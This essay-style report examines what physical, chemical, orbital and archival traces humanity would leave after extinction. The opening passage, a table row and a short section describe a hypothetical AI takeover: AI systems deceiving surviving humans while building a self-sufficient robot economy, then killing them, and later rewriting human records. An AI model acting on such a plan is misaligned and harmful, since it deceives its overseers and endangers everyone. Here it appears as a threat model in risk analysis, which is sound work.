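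Critch and Tsimerman tell a story about AI that kills on purpose. Two AI systems win a world war with human allies, then keep the survivors comfortable and entertained while secretly building a robot economy that needs no people. They kill the remaining humans only once that economy works. The story is only an illustration, but its sequence makes more sense than a sudden attack by a system that still depends on people for electricity.

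The need to wait gives people time and something to watch for. But it doesn't protect them from an AI that misjudges how self-sufficient it is, or one whose goals are too short-term for its own survival to matter. It also doesn't stop people from using AI to make a weapon, since the AI doesn't have to outlive the attack. Cotra warns against waiting for a self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

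### Could technology outlive its makers?

*The Case for Technosignatures* (Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2022) argues that signs of another civilisation's technology could last longer than the life that produced it. The Earth may be habitable for less than another billion years, but machines don't need a habitable planet. Rovers work on Mars, where, as far as anyone knows, nothing is alive. People tend to assume that life would outlast technology because life on Earth is about 4 billion years old and detectable technology is very recent.

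Their main example is a field of solar collectors. The way it reflected light could reveal it long after its builders had died, perhaps for hundreds of millions of years on an airless world, which has no weather. They add that automation and AI could keep machines working long after their makers were gone.

The first claim is much better supported than the second. A broken solar panel still reflects light, so the collectors can last even if nothing works. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, admits that "we do not know the limits of technology's ability to self-maintain". Nothing people have built has come close to testing those limits. Voyager 1 has lasted 49 years, but with a great deal of help from engineers on Earth.

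### What each cause would leave

The table lists inferences about the four layers of digital residue, drawn from the earlier evidence about disasters and storage. Nobody has observed any of these outcomes. The entries for nuclear war are based on the assumption that something else killed the survivors.

| Cause | Objects | Recorded patterns | Decoding | Running machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Burned in many cities, mostly intact elsewhere | Erased by fire in those cities; slow decay elsewhere | Harder where manuals and keys burned | Most stop with the grid, some at once |
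| Pandemic | Left intact at first | Slow decay | Possible in principle; encrypted files stay locked | Most data centres off within about a week |
| Hostile climate | Intact at first, then heat and floods | Faster decay, especially in flash memory | Better if people had time to leave instructions | Run until the last maintainers die or leave |
| AI takeover | Kept in use or scrapped | Copied for as long as the AI wants, or overwritten | Easy for the AI | Kept in use if the AI is self-sufficient |
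| Collider disaster | Vacuum decay erases everything; a black hole or strange matter destroys the Earth | Gone with the objects | Nothing left on Earth to decode | At most, distant spacecraft |

A pandemic would do the least damage to data, at least at first. A hostile climate would do more. By the rule that each 5 °C halves the life of data in unpowered flash memory, buildings 15 °C hotter would keep it for only an eighth as long. But a slow decline would give people years to choose what to save, which a fast pandemic would not. If a collider disaster turned the Earth into a black hole, Voyager 1 might survive. Vacuum decay would reach it about a day after destroying the Earth, because it is now one light-day away.

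The effect of a given cause of extinction can also depend on the technology that exists at the time. If Cotra is right about the 2030s, a natural disease or a terrorist's pathogen could kill every human and leave AI systems maintaining the data centres. The pandemic row would then look more like the AI takeover row.

### Would an AI's files be ours?

A surviving AI could protect human data better than any abandoned archive, because it could replace failing copies. Whether that data would count as humanity's residue depends on what the AI kept.

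An unaltered copy of a family photograph seems easy to count as human data, even if a machine later moved it to a new disk, because people made the picture. A medieval copy of Virgil is still Virgil for the same reason. A translation into the AI's own format should also count if the picture can be recovered from it. Pictures the AI made for itself after the last person died should not count, even if they looked exactly like ours.

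The model's weights are harder to classify, because training mixes human writing into billions of numbers. Some of that writing can still be recovered. In 2025 researchers found that Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time. Few texts are copied as widely as that book, though, and most training text has only a faint influence on a model's output. The weights would be residue in the sense that people made them, but they would be a poor substitute for the texts used to train them.

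The AI would also decide what to keep. It might save chip designs and delete photographs to free up space, or rewrite records to suit its own purposes, and no human would be left to compare them with the originals. Someone who wanted to know what people had been like might learn more from tapes forgotten in a dry mine than from the AI's records, if they could still read the tapes.

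## What traces would remain in rock and in space?

A tape in a dry mine might stay readable for a century or more, but its plastic reel could last for millions of years. If rock preserved the reel or its imprint, the result would be a technofossil. In *Discarded* (2025), the palaeontologist Sarah Gabbott and the geologist Jan Zalasiewicz consider which manufactured things would fossilise and what anyone could learn from the fossils.

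### How an object becomes a fossil

Most things people left in the open would soon disappear. Wright (2017), in *Prior Indigenous Technological Species*, estimated that organic material can rot within weeks, and that weather destroys most exposed rock and metal within centuries or a few thousand years. Very large structures in a suitable climate, such as the Great Pyramids, might last tens of thousands of years.

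An object is much more likely to survive if mud, sand or rubbish covers it quickly and keeps out oxygen, which many microbes and corrosive reactions need. The weight of later sediment then flattens the object, and water seeping through dissolves some materials and deposits minerals in their place. The temperature rises by roughly 25 to 30 °C for each kilometre of depth. If the object dissolves after the mud has hardened, it leaves a hollow in its own shape, as many shells do. Dawe (2026) adds in *Discarded*, a review of the book, that mountain-building can crumple whatever is left.

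Landfills are good places for fossils to form because they are tightly packed, fairly dry and often lined with plastic. But Zalasiewicz points out in Scientific American's *Future Paleontologists Will Understand Modern Humans through Our ‘Technofossils’* that geological processes can bring a landfill back to the surface tens of millions of years later. Weather would then start to destroy it, unless somebody found it first.

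Nobody can run an experiment for millions of years, so Gabbott looks for natural materials that resemble manufactured ones. Some green algae make a polymer almost identical to polyethylene, the plastic in shopping bags, and she says it has survived unchanged in rocks 48 million years old. In *What the archaeologists of the future will discover about us*, Kelleher (2026) makes a similar comparison with kerogen, the organic matter in many sedimentary rocks, some of which is about 50 million years old.

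The algal polymer's survival is good evidence that plastic can last that long, but not that most of it will, because the polymer was in rocks that had stayed cool enough. Heat two to four kilometres down gradually turns kerogen into oil and gas, and it could do the same to plastic. Still, people have made about nine billion tonnes of plastic since the 1950s, so even a tiny surviving fraction would be a lot.

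The fate of concrete is easier to predict because its ingredients resemble limestone and shale, which last extremely well. Abandoned buildings would start to crumble within decades, but the rubble would remain. Some small objects might last even better. Kelleher mentions the ball in the tip of a Bic pen, a one-millimetre sphere of tungsten carbide, which is almost unknown in nature. Bic has sold nearly 150 billion of these pens.

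A city's chance of becoming a fossil would depend largely on whether its land was sinking or rising. New Orleans and Amsterdam are sinking, and rivers could bury them in mud. Zalasiewicz expects the underground parts to survive best, and imagines a future cliff with the outlines of subway tunnels, cables and drains. A mountain city such as La Paz would mostly wash away as gravel.

### What would be left of a phone?

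Gabbott told Kelleher that if future palaeontologists found only smartphones, it would be virtually impossible for them to work out what the phones were. They would do better if they first found typewriters and then laptops, because the keyboards would link typewriters to laptops and the laptop's screen would be a clue to the phone. Specimens would be plentiful, since people threw away more than 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022 and about 80 percent of such waste goes to landfill.

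The silicon in a phone's chips would be a clue by itself, because natural silicon is nearly always combined with oxygen. A sealed chip might keep its shape for a very long time, though the silicon could slowly react with hot water underground.

The memory chips would almost certainly lose their data long before the mud around them turned to rock. A hard disk's magnetic pattern could last longer, but the heat of deep burial would threaten it too. Under the formula for magnetic grains, a disk with an energy ratio of 60 at room temperature would have a ratio of about 47 at 100 °C, a typical temperature three kilometres down. At that temperature, the average grain would flip after about 9,000 years. Corrosion would probably destroy the magnetic layer even sooner, since the layer is only a few millionths of a centimetre thick.

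Data has a better chance of surviving if the pattern is part of an object's shape. The pits on a factory-made CD are about half a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Rock can preserve such fine detail, since fossil feathers more than 100 million years old still contain pigment grains not much larger than that. Some chips also have their start-up instructions built into the layout of their circuits. In principle, someone with a powerful microscope could read either pattern. But the plastic of a CD slowly reacts with water, and a slight distortion could ruin the pattern, so a CD would need extraordinary luck to stay readable.

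Paper may do better than most digital media. Zalasiewicz says a book is at least as likely to fossilise as a leaf, and fossil leaves are common. Someone with enough patience might be able to separate the pages. Gabbott thinks that even if the machines holding cloud data survived, probably nobody could decode it.

### Would anyone notice our layer?

Paddison (2026), in *If another advanced civilization lived on Earth before us, would we know?*, describes a 2017 conversation in which the astrophysicist Adam Frank remarked that Earth had had no other civilisations, and the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt asked, "How do you know that?" Schmidt and Frank (2018) tried to answer in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, named after intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*. They strongly doubt that any earlier industrial civilisation existed, but a geologist in the far future might find ours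 as hard to detect as we would find an earlier one.

Very little of the Earth's ancient surface survives. The oldest large land surface, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. The sea floor holds no sediment older than about 170 million years, because the crust beneath it eventually sinks back into the Earth. Cities cover less than 1 percent of the Earth's surface, and geologists can reach only a tiny fraction of most ancient surfaces. Schmidt and Frank therefore think there is little chance of finding objects or bodies from a civilisation more than about 4 million years old.

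They also note that people have found only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaurs, or a handful for every 100,000 years in which dinosaurs lived. A species as young as ours might therefore be missing from the fossil record. That comparison probably understates our chances of leaving fossils that could be found, because there are more than 8 billion of us and we often bury our dead, which makes fossilisation more likely.

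Chemical traces would be much more widespread than objects. Mud on the deep sea floor builds up by a few centimetres in a thousand years at best, so the whole industrial period might be a layer a few centimetres thick. Schmidt and Frank expect it to contain several unusual things at once:

- Carbon with slightly less of the heavier isotope, carbon-13, because coal, oil and gas come from living things, which take up less of it.
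- Oxygen isotopes in tiny shells that record a warmer ocean.
- Changed nitrogen isotopes from fertiliser, and more lead, chromium, platinum and gold than usual.
- Fossils of rats, mice and cats in many new places, and the disappearance of many other species.

Natural events have left many similar traces before. About 56 million years ago, during the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, a huge amount of carbon entered the air and oceans, perhaps in less than 5,000 years. Volcanic activity is a likely cause. The climate warmed by 5 to 7 °C, and 30 to 50 percent of one group of tiny sea-floor organisms died out. The share of carbon-13 fell, and several metals became more abundant. Schmidt and Frank found that nearly all these changes were similar in direction and size to those humans are causing.

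The present changes seem to be much faster, but a future geologist might not be able to tell. Burrowing animals mix the mud, and dating methods work badly when sediment builds up unevenly, so it may be impossible to show that something happened within a few centuries. For the same reason, the geologist could hardly determine from the rock whether humanity took one year or 500 to die out.

Some traces would be much harder to explain naturally, most obviously plastics. Factories, unlike living things, also often make both mirror-image forms of a molecule together. A large nuclear war might leave detectable amounts of plutonium-244, whereas a pandemic would leave no comparable chemical mark. Plutonium-244 has no known natural source except exploding stars, and its half-life is about 81 million years, so 62 percent of it would remain after 56 million years.

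Zalasiewicz thinks geologists could hardly miss a civilisation like ours. According to tportal's *Je li prije nas na Zemlji živjela druga napredna civilizacija?* (2026), a Croatian summary of the CNN article, he says Schmidt and Frank underestimate both how well things fossilise and how much people have changed the planet. He is confident that no earlier civilisation like ours existed. Wright also thinks geologists would probably have noticed a layer like ours.

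The two sides of this disagreement are partly answering different questions. Schmidt and Frank worry about a species whose industry might not have used plastics and might have left only traces that volcanoes also produce. They accept that our own layer would be abrupt and that its combination of signs might be unique. Even a thin layer can be detected. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported unusual amounts of the metal iridium in a layer of clay only about a centimetre thick. The layer turned out to be debris from the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago. The main uncertainty is how long plastics and other synthetic molecules last in sea-floor mud, which Schmidt and Frank want scientists to study.

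### Traces away from the Earth

According to Wright, mining scars and missing ore might be obvious for millions of years, and a distinct layer of rock for a few hundred million. Nuclear activity also changes the proportions of stable isotopes, and those changes could last "essentially forever". But over hundreds of millions or billions of years, the movement of the Earth's plates would carry nearly all the evidence underground.

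Spacecraft aren't exposed to rain or plate movement, but drag from the thin upper atmosphere slows satellites in low orbit. Most would fall and burn up within decades, according to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026). Before then, many might collide, since no operators would be left to steer them apart. Each collision would make fragments that could hit other satellites.

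Satellites about 36,000 kilometres above the equator orbit once a day, so they stay over the same place. There is almost no air at that height to slow them. Blanco and colleagues report that the dense belt of these satellites would break up through collisions and drifting orbits over tens of thousands of years, until a distant observer could no longer detect it. Some individual satellites could last much longer.

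On the Moon, the main danger to objects is the constant impact of tiny meteorites. Wright expects these to destroy exposed objects over millions of years or more, depending on the objects' size and strength. Studies of rocks from the Apollo landings suggest that the rocks lose up to about a millimetre in a million years. If metal wears at a similar rate, the thinnest walls of the Apollo landers, about 0.3 millimetres thick, would be gone in about 300,000 years, while solid parts a centimetre thick might last 10 million. Meteorites would make holes in the walls much sooner. Buried objects would be safer. On Mars, wind-blown dust wears objects away but can also bury and protect them, so a rover might last a long time under a dune.

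Five probes are leaving the Solar System: Pioneer 10 and 11, Voyager 1 and 2, and New Horizons. Lacki (2026) notes in *Dust to Dust* that an object drifting between planets faces only occasional meteoroids and radiation, and could last for millions of years. Interstellar space has even less dust, so the probes may outlast everything on the Moon's surface, but they would be very hard to find. Voyager 1 carries a record for whoever finds it, but the probe takes nearly 18,000 years to travel one light-year.

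### Traces that outlast their makers

Ćirković, Vukotić and Stojanović (2019), in *Persistence of Technosignatures*, compare the durability of different traces with a simple ratio:

ξ = duration of the trace / lifetime of the civilisation that made it

Ancient Egyptian civilisation lasted roughly 2,768 years, from about 3100 BC to Alexander the Great's conquest in 332 BC. The Egyptians finished the Great Pyramid in about 2560 BC, so by the time of the paper it had stood for about 4,578 years, or about 1.65 times as long as the civilisation lasted. This ratio will keep rising for as long as the pyramid stands. It is only approximate, because civilisations rarely begin or end in a particular year.

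Industrial civilisation is about 300 years old. If it ended now, the estimates for its traces would give these ratios:

| Trace | Estimated duration | Approximate ratio | Source of duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most low-orbit satellites | Decades | Below 1 | Blanco and colleagues |
| Dense belt of satellites at 36,000 km | Tens of thousands of years | 30 to 300 | Blanco and colleagues |
| Objects on the Moon | Millions of years | 3,000 or more | Lacki |
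| Distinct layer in rock | Up to a few hundred million years | Up to about 1 million | Wright |

Most of the data in unpowered memory chips would be lost long before the devices holding it decayed. A memory card's plastic case, for example, could last a million times longer than the data inside.

The ratio measures how long something lasts, not how easily anyone could find it. It also depends on how well people understand the ways a trace could fail. Ćirković and colleagues gave the example of a Dyson sphere, an imaginary structure that surrounds a star to collect its light. They suggested that one could outlast its builders by a factor of 1,000 or more. But no solid structure that big could hold together, so it would have to be a swarm of separate collectors, and Lacki calculates that an abandoned swarm would soon grind itself to dust. If the orbits are random and the swarm is about as thick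 as it is wide:

time between collisions ≈ time for one orbit / share of the star's light that the swarm blocks

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a swarm of solar collectors that blocked nearly all the light would start to destroy itself after about one orbit, or one year. A swarm that blocked a millionth of the light would start to do so after about a million years. Collectors in carefully arranged orbits would be safe until the gravity of the planets disturbed them, which might take roughly 150,000 years. A defunct lander on the Moon could therefore outlast an abandoned Dyson sphere.

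### What happens to radio signals?

Radio transmitters need power, so most would stop within days of the last people dying. The waves they had already sent would keep travelling outwards at the speed of light, so someone 50 light-years away would go on receiving human broadcasts for 50 years after the transmitters failed. The signals would pass each star for only as long as people had been broadcasting, which is a little over a century so far, and nobody who started listening later could recover them.

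The waves also get weaker as they spread. At 100 light-years a signal is a hundredth as strong as at 10. Blanco and colleagues write that focused, high-power signals might be detectable for a few hundred light-years, but ordinary television was never aimed at the stars and is much weaker. Recovering a programme would also require a far stronger signal than detecting that somebody was transmitting. The broadcasts are human data that needs no storage medium, but in practice they would soon be unreadable.

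### Could a distant observer tell how we died?

In *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015) used the Earth as a test case for what astronomers near another star might see if a civilisation destroyed itself. They mostly studied how light from the planet's star changes as it passes through the atmosphere.

| Cause | Possible signs | How long they last |
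|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Gamma-ray flash, glowing air, damaged ozone layer, dust | Up to 5 years |
| Engineered disease | Ethane and methane from decaying bodies | 1 to 30 years |
| Self-copying machines | Dusty air and artificial deserts | More than 1,000 years |
| Industrial pollution | Synthetic gases | 10 to 100,000 years |
| Collisions between satellites | A ring of debris | Less than 100,000 years |

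The signs of nuclear war would be brief and hard to see. An observer would have to be nearer than Saturn for the flash from all the world's weapons to look as bright as one unusually close gamma-ray burst. To be visible from outside the Solar System, the explosions would have to release at least a billion times as much energy. The air might glow green for several years, but dust would partly hide the glow. The dust would not be clear evidence of war, because an asteroid impact could also fill the air with it. Stevens and colleagues conclude that an observer would need to see several of these signs in quick succession to identify a nuclear war.

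The 30-year figure is for a disease that killed all animals. One that killed only humans would be even harder to detect, because the gases would return to normal within about a year. Self-copying machines would leave the clearest evidence, and they are the only cause in the table whose signs could not also come from a civilisation that was still alive. If they turned a quarter of living matter into tiny grains, the planet's surface might brighten noticeably when its star lit it head-on, as the Moon does when full. Winds and rivers would take thousands of years to carry the grains into the sea.

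An observer who could measure three industrial gases in the air might be able to estimate roughly when their production ended, because they break down at different rates. According to Blanco and colleagues, CFC-11 lasts about 55 years in the air on average, CFC-12 about 140, and hexafluoroethane, which has no known natural source, about 10,000. If all production stopped, after 500 years about 0.01 percent of the CFC-11 would remain, along with 3 percent of the CFC-12 and 95 percent of the hexafluoroethane.

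But the observer couldn't tell whether the people had died. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs, so the amounts of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the air are falling even though billions of people are alive. And if AI systems killed everyone and kept the factories running, the gases might not change.

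## Which archives are built to outlast us, and could anyone read them?

Fading industrial gases might show a distant observer that factories had stopped, but would reveal almost nothing about the people who ran them. Several companies, universities and charities have tried to leave a fuller record in materials that need no power or repairs. One group claims its medium could last billions of times longer than the universe has existed.

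### How the media hold data

Microsoft's Project Silica writes data inside glass. A laser pulse lasting less than a trillionth of a second changes how light passes through a microscopic spot, called a voxel. A microscope can detect the change. *Laser-written glass plates could store data for thousands of years* (Dumé, 2026) reports that a plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick could hold 4.8 terabytes in about 300 layers. At the reported speed of 25.6 million bits a second, filling the plate would take about 17 days.

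Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* explains that the team's latest paper, published in *Nature* in February 2026, adds a version in borosilicate glass, the cheaper kind used in oven doors. Black (2026), the project's research director, gives its capacity as 2 terabytes in a set of slides titled *Project Silica*. Microsoft has stored a Superman film on glass, and GitHub (2020), which hosts software projects, reported that the team had also stored 6,000 of its most popular projects. The research ended in 2025. Black says the laser is the only remaining obstacle to commercial use.

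Peter Kazansky's group at the University of Southampton, whose earlier work led to Project Silica, also writes in quartz glass. Its laser makes tiny pits that contain finer gratings. Each pit's position supplies three dimensions of data, and the grating's direction and effect on light supply two more, so the group calls the medium "5D". The University of Southampton's *Eternal 5D data storage could record the history of humankind* (2016) gives the capacity as 360 terabytes a disc. But the inventors' article, SPIE's *Eternal 5D data storage via ultrafast-laser writing in glass*, describes this as a capacity that could be reached with a sharper lens and a shorter wavelength.

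The group has stored much less. The University of Southampton (2013) announced the method with a 300-kilobyte text file. The university's *Human genome stored on everlasting memory crystal* (2024) reports that the group later stored the King James Bible, the Magna Carta and other documents, and then a human genome. *Optical data storage has virtually unlimited lifetime* (2014) gives the writing speed at the time as 6 kilobytes a second. At that speed, writing 360 terabytes would take about 1,900 years. The group has since reached about 230 kilobytes a second, at which it would take about 50 years.

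DNA is far more compact. It is a chain of four kinds of chemical "letter", so each letter can represent two bits. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of DNA Data Storage* (2022) calculates that 5 grams could in principle hold a billion terabytes. Long-life tests have stored tiny amounts of data by comparison. Robert Grass and colleagues in Zurich encoded Switzerland's Federal Charter and a text by Archimedes in DNA, then sealed it in microscopic beads of silica, the main ingredient of glass. They recovered both texts without errors after storing the DNA in harsh conditions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Could we preserve our data in DNA?* (2015).

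The largest of these archives uses photographic film. In July 2020 GitHub's partners put 186 reels holding 21 terabytes of software in a disused coal mine in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. Hackaday's *Why Did GitHub Ship All Our Software Off to the Arctic?* (2020) explains that each frame stores data as a two-dimensional barcode of 8.8 million pixels. The film is polyester coated with silver compounds. New Atlas' *GitHub buries 21 TB of open source data in an Arctic archive* reports that the film's maker, Piql, says it can last up to 1,000 years, based on the company's own simulated ageing tests. Hackaday gives the official rating as 500 years.

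The Long Now Foundation's Rosetta Disk, a nickel disc about 7.6 centimetres wide, can be read without a computer. It is etched with microscopic images of some 13,000 pages about more than 1,500 languages, and the foundation expects it to last for thousands of years. An Austrian project called Memory of Mankind prints text and pictures on ceramic tiles and keeps them in a salt mine at Hallstatt, along with Southampton's genome crystal. The German company Cerabyte stores digital data by using a laser to make tiny holes in a ceramic film on glass. It claims that the medium will last more than 5,000 years, and in 2025 it boiled a sample in salt water and baked it at 250 °C. These demonstrations show that the material is tough but don't measure how fast it decays. Clay tablets in museums are better evidence that ceramic lasts, because people can still read some that are about 5,000 years old.

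### Lifetimes measured in an oven

Nobody can wait 10,000 years for a test result. Engineers instead heat a medium, measure how fast it fails, and calculate how fast it would fail at an ordinary temperature. They usually use the Arrhenius equation:

k = A exp(−E/RT)

Here k is the failure rate, T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant, and A is a constant for the material. E is the activation energy, the energy barrier to the damaging reaction. The formula for magnetic grains on a hard disk has the same form.

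Coudy, Colotte and colleagues (2021), in *Long term conservation of DNA at ambient temperature*, applied the Arrhenius equation to dried DNA sealed in small steel capsules. They heated the capsules at five temperatures between 100 and 140 °C, for between two minutes and two days, and measured the rate at which the DNA chains broke (k). When they plotted the logarithm of k against 1/T, where T is the absolute temperature, the points lay close to a straight line. Its slope gave an activation energy (E) of 197 kilojoules per mole.

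On that line, half of all fragments 150 letters long would break in about an hour and a half at 120 °C. The ratio of the rates at 120 and 25 °C is:

k(120 °C) / k(25 °C) = exp[(E/R) × (1/298 − 1/393)] ≈ 220 million

Multiplying an hour and a half by 220 million gives a half-life of about 38,000 years at 25 °C.

A small error in E changes the half-life a lot because E is inside the exponential. If the rate at 120 °C is right, lowering E by 10 percent cuts the half-life to about 5,600 years, and raising it by 10 percent increases the half-life to about 260,000 years. With an E of 155, the value Coudy and colleagues cite for DNA in silica, the half-life would be about 600 years.

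Coudy and colleagues also estimated that the fragments would take 1.07 million years to shrink to 25 letters, roughly the shortest useful length for sequencing. That seems to be an arithmetic error, since their formula and rate give about 340,000 years. The team included employees of Imagene, which makes the capsules.

Silica protects DNA less well than sealed steel, partly because silica contains some water. *DNA stability* (Matange, Tuck and Keung, 2021) cites estimates that DNA in silica lasts from decades to millions of years, depending on the temperature. The table compares the claims for the main storage media.

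| Medium | Test | Lifetime inferred from it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Silica glass | Repeated heating to 500 °C | 10,000 years at 290 °C | Dumé |
| Southampton crystal | Accelerated ageing | About 3 × 10²⁰ years at 30 °C; 13.8 billion years at 189 °C | SPIE |
| DNA in sealed steel | 100 to 140 °C for up to 2 days | Half-life of 38,000 years at 25 °C | Coudy and colleagues |
| DNA in silica | 60 to 70 °C | 20 to 90 years at room temperature; 2,000 at 9.4 °C; over 2 million at −18 °C | Matange and colleagues |
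| Archival film | Maker's simulated ageing | Up to 1,000 years | New Atlas |

DNA in silica would last the estimated 2 million years only if its freezer kept working. If the power failed and the DNA warmed to −4 °C, a plausible temperature in permafrost, the estimate would fall to about 50,000 years, assuming an activation energy of 155 kJ/mol for DNA decay.

Estimates of how long DNA lasts also vary widely. *DNA Data Storage* lists half-lives at 25 °C of 100 years and 1 million years for DNA in the same kind of steel capsule, based on different experiments. *Integrating DNA Encapsulates and Digital Microfluidics for Automated Data Storage in DNA* reports that researchers recovered 7,373 DNA sequences after four days at 70 °C. They counted this as 116 years at room temperature, but that figure depends on the formula for converting time at 70 °C to time at room temperature.

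Southampton's inventors say their estimate of the crystal's lifetime at room temperature could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. That range covers measurement error, but not the chance that something else destroys the crystal first. TechRadar's *Groundbreaking 5D memory crystal storage* points out that such claims rest on material science, with little record of actual use.

### What the oven leaves out

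Heating a storage medium in an oven speeds up damage that depends on heat, but the medium may fail in another way. *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium* (2013) describes a disc that stores data in tungsten embedded in a hard ceramic. The researchers calculated that an hour at 188 °C would cause as much drift in the tungsten atoms as a million years of storage, and the data survived that test. At higher temperatures, however, internal stress cracked the top layer and made the data unreadable, and the calculation didn't cover that kind of failure.

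Project Silica's test has the same limitation. Black told Dumé that its 10,000-year figure doesn't account for mechanical stress or chemical corrosion. The estimate is for plates kept at 290 °C, hotter than anyone plans to store them, so breakage and water are probably greater dangers than heat. Glass reacts with water, but slowly. Archaeologists date tools made of obsidian, a natural glass, by measuring how far water has soaked in, often only a few thousandths of a millimetre after thousands of years. The voxels are deeper than that, and a broken plate would still have data in its pieces.

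*Information-Theoretic Foundations of DNA Data Storage* cites DNA from a mammoth tooth that had been in Siberian permafrost for more than a million years. Only short fragments survived, and scientists put them in order by comparing them with the elephant genome. A future reader of a library stored in DNA would have no similar guide. Matange and colleagues note that researchers often find only the most abundant sequences in old samples, and that the half-life of DNA in fossils is roughly 500 years. They suggest that laboratories run tests at normal temperatures for at least a human generation.

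Even an indestructible medium could be lost along with the place that holds it. The Svalbard archive should stay below freezing without power, according to History of Information's *The Arctic World Archive Intends to Preserve Digital Data on Piql Film* (2020). But Svalbard is one of the fastest-warming places on Earth. In 2016 water got into the entrance tunnel of the nearby seed vault, although it froze before reaching the seeds. The mountain might protect the film for its rated 500 years. Over tens of thousands of years, returning glaciers could block the mine or grind away part of the mountain, leaving even undamaged glass out of reach.

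### Archives away from the Earth

The best-known archives in space are the records on the two Voyager probes. Each is a gold-plated copper disc with 115 pictures, greetings in 55 languages and about 90 minutes of music. The makers expected the records to last about a billion years, which is plausible because interstellar space is nearly empty. An aluminium cover protects the grooves. The cover carries a small patch of uranium-238, which decays at a known rate, so a finder could work out the record's age.

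The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, has tried to put much larger libraries on the Moon. Its first, carried on the Israeli lander Beresheet, was a stack of 25 nickel discs, each about 0.04 millimetres thick. The first four discs had tiny images of about 60,000 pages, including language lessons and instructions for decoding the rest. The other 21 held digital data, including most of the English Wikipedia.

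Beresheet crashed on 11 April 2019, at roughly a kilometre a second. A NASA orbiter photographed a dark mark about 10 metres across at the crash site, but the picture isn't sharp enough to show the discs. The foundation thinks the library probably survived, either whole or in a few large pieces. That is possible, since thin metal discs can bend without losing everything etched on them, but nobody has seen the discs since the crash. If the stack is exposed and wears as fast as the Apollo rocks, its outermost disc could be gone in about 40,000 years. If that disc is one of the four with the instructions, part of the guide to reading the data would be lost before the data itself.

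Another Arch library burned up in January 2024 when the Peregrine lander fell back to Earth. The foundation says a third reached the Moon the following month on the Odysseus lander, which tipped onto its side.

### From an object to its meaning

Someone who came across one of these archives would have several problems to solve before learning anything from it:

notice the object → see the marks → recover the ones and zeros → work out the format → understand the language

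A finder could easily miss the most compact media. DNA in silica looks like a little white powder, and a sheet of glass doesn't look like it holds data. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* says the film's physical survival matters less than "whether anyone will know or care enough" to keep it. The company put the reels in a 1,400-kilogram steel vault covered in computer-generated art. Memory of Mankind gives contributors ceramic tokens with a map to the mine, so that one token found anywhere could lead to the archive.

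The marks on film and nickel are the easiest to see because they need only magnification. Project Silica's plates need a special microscope, and turning its images into bits is even harder. In the borosilicate version, neighbouring voxels blur into each other so much that Microsoft uses a machine-learning program to separate them. Someone who found a plate but lacked that program would have to work out what the blurred patterns meant.

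DNA has an advantage here if intelligent life evolves again on Earth, because future biologists would have their own reasons to study it. They might notice that the sequences came from no known organism, but they would still have to work out the code. In Grass's archive, every two bytes of data became three code symbols, and the sequences of 158 letters also contained an index and extra symbols for correcting errors, according to ChemistryViews' *Long-Term Storage of Digital Information in DNA*. Grass compared the error correction to drawing a parabola. Three points define the curve, so with five you can still draw it if one gets lost or moves. The extra points may puzzle anyone who doesn't already know that the curve is a parabola.

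GitHub's reels contain a readable guide in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish. IFLScience's *An Apocalypse-Proof Arctic Vault Has Just Received 21 Trillion Bytes of Code* quotes the guide's warning that decoding the data without computers would be possible in theory but "very tedious and difficult". GitHub later added the Tech Tree, a collection of mostly readable works about how computers and software work. According to Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree*, hardly any of these works were written for unknown readers in the distant future. They would be very useful to people who had lost their computers, but only if those people still knew one of the languages.

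A language can stay unreadable even when the writing is legible. Linear A, a script used on Crete about 3,500 years ago, is still undeciphered. Scholars can guess the sounds of many of its signs because a related script, Linear B, has been deciphered and records an early form of Greek. But nobody knows what language Linear A records. The people who wrote it had human bodies, kept sheep and counted in tens, so we have far more in common with them than an alien would have with us.

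### Why compressed files look random

Code-breakers look for patterns. In English, for example, "e" is the most common letter and "q" nearly always comes before "u". Compression saves space by removing such patterns. Suppose a message contains only two letters, A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, in no particular order. The average information in each letter, in bits, is:

H = 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47

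A thousand letters therefore compress to only about 470 bits. In a perfectly compressed version, ones and zeros would be equally common and no bit would help to predict the next, so a reader would have no uneven patterns to help work out the code. Compression also makes damage more serious, because one wrong bit can spoil everything that follows, while in plain text it usually spoils one letter.

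Real compressed files still have some regular parts, such as headers, and the rules for unpacking them are short, so a determined reader with many examples might work them out. Strong encryption is much harder to undo, because the rules aren't enough without the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A machine that tried a trillion trillion keys a second would need about 4 × 10⁴⁵ years to test them all. Unless a finder found the key or a flaw in the method, well-encrypted photographs would be unreadable even if every bit survived.

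Uncompressed pictures are the easiest data to recognise, because each row of pixels looks much like the one above it. A finder can try different row lengths until an image appears. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake tested a related idea by sending other scientists a string of 551 ones and zeros. Since 551 is 19 × 29, the bits can fill a rectangle in only two ways, one of which showed a picture. The recipients knew they had been sent a message, but only one of them, the engineer Bernard Oliver, is said to have worked it out.

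### Would an AI model be easier to use?

The weights of a large language model look like a promising archive, because a working model could answer questions about what people knew. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up about 140 gigabytes, so one of Project Silica's larger plates could hold more than 30 copies. In 2025 researchers shrank such files by about 30 percent without losing any information, which shows that the weights contain some patterns a finder could notice.

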